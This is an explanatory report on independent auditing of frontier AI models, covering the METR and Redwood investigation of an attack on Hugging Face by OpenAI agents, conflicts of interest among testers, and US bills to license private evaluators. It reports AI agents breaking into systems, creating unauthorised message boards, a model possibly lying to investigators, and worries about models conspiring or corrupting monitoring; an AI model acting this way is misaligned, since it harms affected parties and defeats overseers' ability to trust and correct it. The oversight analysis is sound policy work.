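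The AI agents that analysed most of the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts its share of the activity at roughly 5%. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. They could not rule out that it had lied to them. A reader commenting on the copy of *Brief independent investigation* posted on the forum LessWrong objected that this method would fail completely if the models were conspiring. Using a rival company's model would have been safer, but OpenAI would have had to let confidential records pass through a competitor's system.

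OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the terms, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators stated that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. In a footnote, they also admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

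The admission makes the investigators seem more honest, but it also gives readers reason to think the report is gentler on OpenAI than it might have been. Any tester in their place would have felt some of the same pressure, because OpenAI could have refused access.

The Democratic congressman Greg Casar complained to Sam Altman that "hand-picked investigators" with "six days of supervised access" were no substitute for publishing the records. But Casar (2026) also relied on the investigators' figures to argue that the attack was far larger than OpenAI had first suggested.

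### Marriages, old colleagues and free credits

By September some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing testers were too closely tied to the leading AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) lists the ties that critics had pointed out at METR. Some people there had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a possible threat to humanity. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

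These complaints imply opposite biases. An investigator who believes that AI may destroy humanity might exaggerate a danger, while one with a spouse on OpenAI's board might play it down. These biases would not necessarily cancel out, because an investigator could overstate the danger of AI in general and still be lenient with one company. But neither complaint shows that a particular finding is wrong. The best check would be for another team to examine the same transcripts, which OpenAI has not released.

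METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The second point answers the claim that Christiano was on the board during the investigation, but METR's reply leaves out when Christiano and OpenAI began discussing the appointment. The claim about funding needs qualifying because, although METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR can't pay salaries with credits, and without them it could not have analysed so many transcripts in six days. But the credits make METR more dependent on the developers' goodwill, as does its access to unreleased models.

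AI companies and safety officials defend the overlap by saying that the field has always been small and that people from the leading developers are well suited to testing models. This is a reasonable defense of testers who used to work for a developer, because few people learn how the best models work anywhere else. It is a weaker defense of testers who still have an interest in a developer. Medicare's new rule for hospital accreditors bars inspectors from facilities in which they have an interest, but doesn't bar everyone who has worked in a hospital. AI testers could adopt the same rule and publish each investigator's interests alongside the findings.

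Other kinds of tester also have ties to developers. Commercial evaluators such as Irregular sell their services to the developers whose models they test. AISI takes no fee, but it hired leaders from DeepMind in its first months and has since signed research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A government tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to embarrass it, although finding a serious fault might impress the company more.

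A small field also makes it harder to find an independent reviewer when a tester fails. AISI said in August that it planned to have METR review its July incident, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced a similar plan for Anthropic's incidents and AISI's. METR was not a complete outsider, because AISI already used one of its methods. A private body would also be checking a state institute, the reverse of the arrangement in American hospitals.

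### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed safety staff Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of it. Their careers show how small the field is. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at AISI, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research.

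OpenAI said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI did not publish details or connect the dismissals with METR.

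Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said she was dismissed for opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the account for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed that access when she asked. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to humans, believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its commercial interests.

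In a joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press. They wrote that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they stood. If so, both sides could be partly right. Korbak might have meant no harm when he told METR something that OpenAI later decided was confidential, and OpenAI might not have wanted to punish concern about safety. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen enough evidence to decide. Only Korbak's explanation involves METR.

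Whichever account is true, other employees may become more cautious because they don't know what the three did wrong. That would make an outside assessor's work harder, since assessors can only request records they know exist. METR and Redwood's investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the company had assembled the records. Several researchers also said the models had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May, a period outside the scope of the investigation.

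Suppose three of nine employees know about a problem that the investigators have not asked about, and each has an independent 50% chance of mentioning it. The investigators then have an 88% chance of hearing about it. If fear of dismissal lowers each person's chance to 10%, the investigators' chance falls to 27%, and they may mistake the silence for good news. The letter therefore asked OpenAI to set out clearly what employees may tell outside safety organisations. Even fairly strict rules would help if they were clear, because employees could speak freely within them.

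The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict outsiders' access. OpenAI continued the work, and on 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, for the first phase of a programme of embedded assessments. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised outside evaluators in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. There is no public evidence that the dismissals caused this shortfall.

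### Other candidates for the job

The White House preferred companies to police themselves. An official told Axios in September that if companies thought the situation was so dire, they had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". OpenAI had just disclosed six more incidents and proposed a voluntary reporting system, with outside auditors for complicated cases. Henry Papadatos, who runs the campaign group SaferAI, welcomed such efforts but objected that they depended entirely on the companies' goodwill.

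The Hugging Face attack shows that even an honest developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. According to Casar, OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether its data was safe, and on 20 July it found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic, by contrast, found its three incidents by going back through its test records, so companies can police themselves better when they have a reason to look.

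Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. Rivals have the skill and computing power to do this well. Unlike an auditor who wants to be hired again, they gain from finding faults, but they also gain from exaggerating them. A developer would be reluctant to show a competitor an unreleased model, though rivals can test each other's open-weight models without an agreement. If only two laboratories took part, each could go easy on the other in return for the same treatment. Assigning reviewers at random from a larger group, as the Gujarat experiment did with pollution auditors, would make this harder.

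A former adviser to President Trump proposed John Carmack, a programmer famous for early video games. Carmack earned his reputation outside the AI safety field, but one person could not have read the 1,300 Hugging Face transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

Large contractors have the staff for such work. Booz Allen, which works for the US military and other government agencies, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Axios that many existing tests look only at performance and ignore, for example, how often a model writes insecure software or how much its answers vary with the wording of a request. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so it benefits if people think the existing ones are inadequate, but anyone could check the complaint by reading the tests. The company would be harder to accuse of belonging to the AI safety movement. But if it judged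 models for the government, whose contracts it depends on, it would have a reason not to contradict officials who had already decided that a model was safe or dangerous.

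## Proposals to license private AI evaluators, 2024 to 2026

METR, Irregular and Booz Allen need no licence to judge an AI model, and no federal law determines whose judgment prevails if one of them disagrees with the US government. In July 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would license private evaluators and let the Commerce secretary suspend a model in an emergency. Other proposals rely on public testers or on a new body to inspect the evaluators.

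### Regulatory markets

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would set the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one. The private regulators would choose their own methods and compete for business, while the government would check their results and withdraw licences from those that failed to achieve the outcome.

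A private regulator can pay higher salaries than a government and change its tests without waiting for new legislation. But developers would have a reason to choose a lenient one, as bond issuers do with credit rating agencies, so the scheme relies on the government to notice bad results. That is feasible for cars, because crashes are common enough to count, but AI catastrophes would be too rare to show which private regulator was failing. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

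The main advocate of this approach in American politics is Fathom, a nonprofit that calls the private bodies independent verification organizations, or IVOs. It backed SB 813, a 2025 California bill that would have let developers volunteer for certification by state-approved bodies. As an incentive, certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage. This would also have made it harder for someone hurt by a wrongly certified model to win damages. The bill did not pass that year.

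### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft would make verification compulsory, but passing it would not protect a developer from lawsuits. It would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at how developers develop models, whatever the verifier found.

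CAISI's director would license the IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its benchmarks and methods that the director found adequate. Every developer with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to "retain" a licensed IVO. The draft has no procedure for assigning one, so developers would choose their own and presumably pay it. The IVO could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, and would report to CAISI every six months.

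The IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough, as well as whether it had followed the rules. Precautions are good enough, under the draft's definition, if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. The draft gives no formula, but if B is the benefit, L the loss in a catastrophe and p its probability, the natural reading is that a model passes when

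B > pL.

If L is $1 trillion, a model with benefits of $20 billion passes as long as p is below 2%. A model with benefits of $100 billion passes as long as p is below 10%, so a more useful model can pass at a higher risk. An IVO that put p at 1% and an institute that put it at 3% would disagree about whether the first model passes but agree that the second does. The result therefore depends heavily on B, which AI testers have little practice in estimating. The developer knows most about B and has a reason to exaggerate it.

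If the IVO finds a fault, it recommends a correction. Within 30 days the developer must tell CAISI what it has done or plans to do, and include the IVO's signed opinion on whether that is enough. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million a day from a developer that hired no IVO, denied it access or filed a misleading report. The draft sets no penalty for rejecting the IVO's advice, although CAISI can require some corrections by regulation. If a developer's failure to comply creates an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO has seven days to alert the attorney general, who can ask a court for an injunction.

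CAISI would publish summaries of its combined findings, but the individual reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

The draft also protects the IVO from lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so it would owe them nothing for carelessness. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for some protection because auditors have far less money than developers and might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems. But the threat of damages, which TÜV Rheinland eventually faced, also encourages care. Suppose an IVO can save $1 million by skipping an expensive study, has a 5% chance of being found out, and would then lose a licence worth $10 million. The expected penalty is $0.5 million, so the IVO gains by skipping the study. If it could also owe $40 million in damages, the expected penalty would be $2.5 million,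 more than it would save.

The government would therefore control an IVO mainly through the licence. CAISI would have to revoke the licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out not to meet the standard.

Many observers doubted that the draft would get out of committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

### The FRONTIER Act

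Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's main AI safety provisions into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, and introduced it on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). The bill would put a new under secretary for AI security, appointed by the Commerce secretary, in charge of licensing instead of CAISI's director. Only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need an IVO.

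Large developers in a lower tier need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. The bill has no such fee rule for IVOs, but it would require the under secretary to write rules on their conflicts of interest.

The bill does more than the draft to ensure that findings are disclosed. The IVO must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, which gives the developer less chance to soften it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and the under secretary can review redactions that officials consider excessive. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had much more control over what they could publish than a developer would have under the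 bill.

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company that made it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

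Anthropic had no such procedure when Howard Lutnick restricted Fable 5 in June. According to the summary, the bill's procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, though a secretary might still restrict one under another law by citing a different reason.

The bill does much less to make the secretary listen to testers. The secretary must consult the under secretary but can ignore the advice, and must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has already published methods that apply to the case. If the department had published none, the secretary could suspend a model with only a written explanation.

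Verification might also start late, because developers would not need an IVO until a year after the government licensed the first one able to take clients. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a different plan for federal rules, published on OpenAI's website, for relying on third-party audits whose methods do not yet exist. If the same is true of the bill, an honest under secretary might find nobody to license. Meanwhile, the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit rules, such as those in Illinois's SB 315.

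In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### How hard the auditor looked

A "pass" from an IVO is hard to interpret without knowing how much the IVO could see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026, proposes that every audit state one of four assurance levels:

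| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that need skilled elicitation | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Some of the models' inner workings, training logs, records of decisions, and interviews with staff | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
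| 3 | Years | Every model's inner workings, and any system, process or employee | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | All of this, plus checks on computer hardware and inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends level 1 for every frontier system and level 2 soon for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Level 4 might one day help the United States and China verify an AI safety agreement, since each would assume the other was trying to cheat.

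Auditors at the higher levels examine the whole company. An auditor who studies only the best-known product can assess it correctly but miss a riskier internal model or a customer's version with weaker safeguards. An audit's conclusion lapses once the system it covers changes significantly.

To protect auditors' independence, the paper proposes barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Staff who moved between developers and auditors would have to wait before working on certain audits. Audit firms would keep auditing separate from consulting and avoid relying heavily on one client. Other professions often cap one client's share of a firm's fees at 10% or 15%, but AI auditors may need a higher cap because there are so few frontier developers.

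At level 3 the money must come from someone other than the developer. The paper suggests insurers, business customers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator, but doesn't recommend one because there is little evidence on which works best. The Gujarat experiment, which paid auditors from a central pool, is some evidence for the fund.

A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee all this, using government-approved standards. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper also proposes measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, which nobody did for the state inspectors whose findings were used to calculate the hospital disparity rate. Arbitrators would settle disputes between an auditor and a company, but the paper proposes no equivalent for disputes between an auditor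 and a government.

Some co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, the company that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories. Such organisations could gain work if governments adopted the proposal, though the limits on access and payment would constrain them. Another co-author, Bri Treece, works for Fathom.

### The case for public auditors

Under the licensing bills, private bodies could end up running some of the most sensitive tests. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, argue that governments should take part in those tests directly. They studied nine auditing systems, mostly American, covering products and systems as varied as aircraft, radio devices, company accounts and medical software. From these they derived three steps for deciding who should audit:

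1. Judge how critical the audit is. This depends on how badly outsiders could be hurt, how uncertain the risk is, how much it costs to verify the company's claims, and how sensitive the information is.
2. Ask who has, or could build, the staff, expertise and access to do the work efficiently. Efficiency counts for more when the audit is less critical.
3. Choose who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it, which may be three different bodies.

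In aviation, which is highly critical, American officials are heavily involved in all three tasks. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors. Market concentration also matters, because a public body can examine the models of a few large developers but would need private help if there were hundreds.

A test of whether a model could help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus is critical on every count in the first step. An outbreak would harm people who had never used the model, and nobody knows how well test results predict real attacks. A realistic version requires expensive, supervised laboratory work, and an attacker could use the answers as instructions.

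In the second step, a government institute with access to secret knowledge about weapons could design the test with a nonprofit that has specialists in biological risk, such as SecureBio. A secure laboratory could run the test with officials present, and the institute could then make the judgment. A private auditor could check whether the developer has a sensible procedure for handling biological risks, because this check requires fewer secrets and a mistake in it would be less dangerous.

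Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the nine systems worked. They assume that an audit works best when the auditor suits the risk, so their cases are better evidence of what governments usually do than of what governments should do. They also count public bodies among the most independent auditors. This is reasonable if the worry is pressure from developers, but public bodies can also face pressure from government. Two years later, American officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. Staffing is a more immediate problem, because the paper estimates that a large jurisdiction such as the EU might need hundreds of public auditors, many times the staff that the EU's enforcement unit had in August.

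Robert Trager, one of the co-authors, also worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*. The two proposals are partly compatible, because both involve private auditors under public oversight. They differ mainly on who should judge the most dangerous abilities.

### Certifying the management system

Companies can already buy certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 that describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The organisation must set a policy, give named people responsibility, assess risks and effects on the public, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. A certifier reads the records and interviews staff. Certificates usually last three years, with yearly visits during that time.

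A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in 2025. It covers the competence of certifiers' auditors and how they carry out audits. In Britain the national accreditation body, UKAS, assesses certifiers.

Neither standard tests what a model can do, and the developer largely decides how much risk to accept. A developer that measured a dangerous ability, recorded the result and released the model under its own policy might still keep its certificate. The standards are useful in a narrower way, because a certifier can discover without seeing the model that a company has no record of who approved a release. Such a company will struggle to explain the release afterwards.

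### One disagreement under five designs

| Design | Who pays? | Who selects the assessor? | Who re-checks? | Who may warn the public? | Whose verdict prevails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs | CAISI can order another audit | CAISI, in combined summaries | CAISI's on licences; a court's on injunctions |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs | The under secretary can order another assessment | Developer must publish a redacted report | The Commerce secretary's in an emergency, subject to the courts |
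| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Developer at first; others from level 3 | Not settled | Auditor of auditors | Company publishes a summary, which the auditor confirms is fair | An arbitrator's, between auditor and company |
| Stein and colleagues | Taxpayers and industry fees | Public body, for critical tests | Public body reviews private audits | Regulator | The public body's on critical tests |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Developer | Developer | Accreditor checks the certifier | No duty on the certifier | The certifier's, on the certificate only |

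Suppose a model with benefits of $20 billion could cause a loss of $1 trillion, so that it passes if the probability of that loss, p, is below 2%. A licensed IVO tests the public version for six weeks, with the safeguards on, and puts p at 1%. A state institute tests the model without safeguards, using secret questions, and finds that the model gives a novice substantial help with a virus. The institute then gets past the safeguards in two days and puts p at 3%.

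Under the June draft, CAISI is both the institute and the licensing body. If its director trusts the institute's result, the IVO loses its licence. That would be awkward, because the director had earlier found the IVO's methods adequate, and other developers may depend on the same IVO. The model could stay on sale. The developer hired a verifier, opened its records and filed its reports, so the attorney general would have little basis for a case unless the developer had broken some other rule.

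The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce secretary suspend the model, and the developer would surely present the IVO's report at the hearing. Much of the argument would be about whether a 3% chance is an "imminent" catastrophic risk, which the bill defines only as one that is "present or impending". If the secretary decides not to act, the developer must still publish the IVO's favourable report, but the bill's assessment procedure doesn't require anyone to publish the institute's unfavourable one, so readers would see only the favourable report.

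If followed properly, the frontier auditing proposal would probably do the most to explain the disagreement. The IVO would state in its report that it had done a level 1 audit of the public version, so readers would know that the results revealed little about the model without safeguards. The auditor of auditors could have another firm test the institute's method for bypassing the safeguards. But this might take weeks, and nobody in the scheme could stop sales in the meantime.

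If governments followed Stein and colleagues, the IVO would supply some of the evidence and the institute would judge it. A regulator could then act on a single official verdict, which is quicker. But if the institute were wrong, or a minister had pressed it to exaggerate, no private assessor would have the standing to contradict it, and the developer would have to persuade a court.

If a public safety institute warned that a model was dangerous, an ISO certifier could check at its next visit whether the developer had recorded the warning, assigned someone to deal with it and followed its own procedure. If so, the developer could keep its certificate, even though the institute still thought the model dangerous.

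The dispute is harder to resolve if the institute is AISI and the developer is American. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO must report within seven days if it decides that new information has invalidated an earlier finding. A public warning from AISI might therefore lead the IVO to change its finding, but the IVO could also decide that AISI was wrong.

Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, but the United States did not. The agreement would not help much. The Next Web reported that it promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no common limits on risk. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would include independent checks. Britain plans to seek agreement on it during its G20 presidency in 2027.
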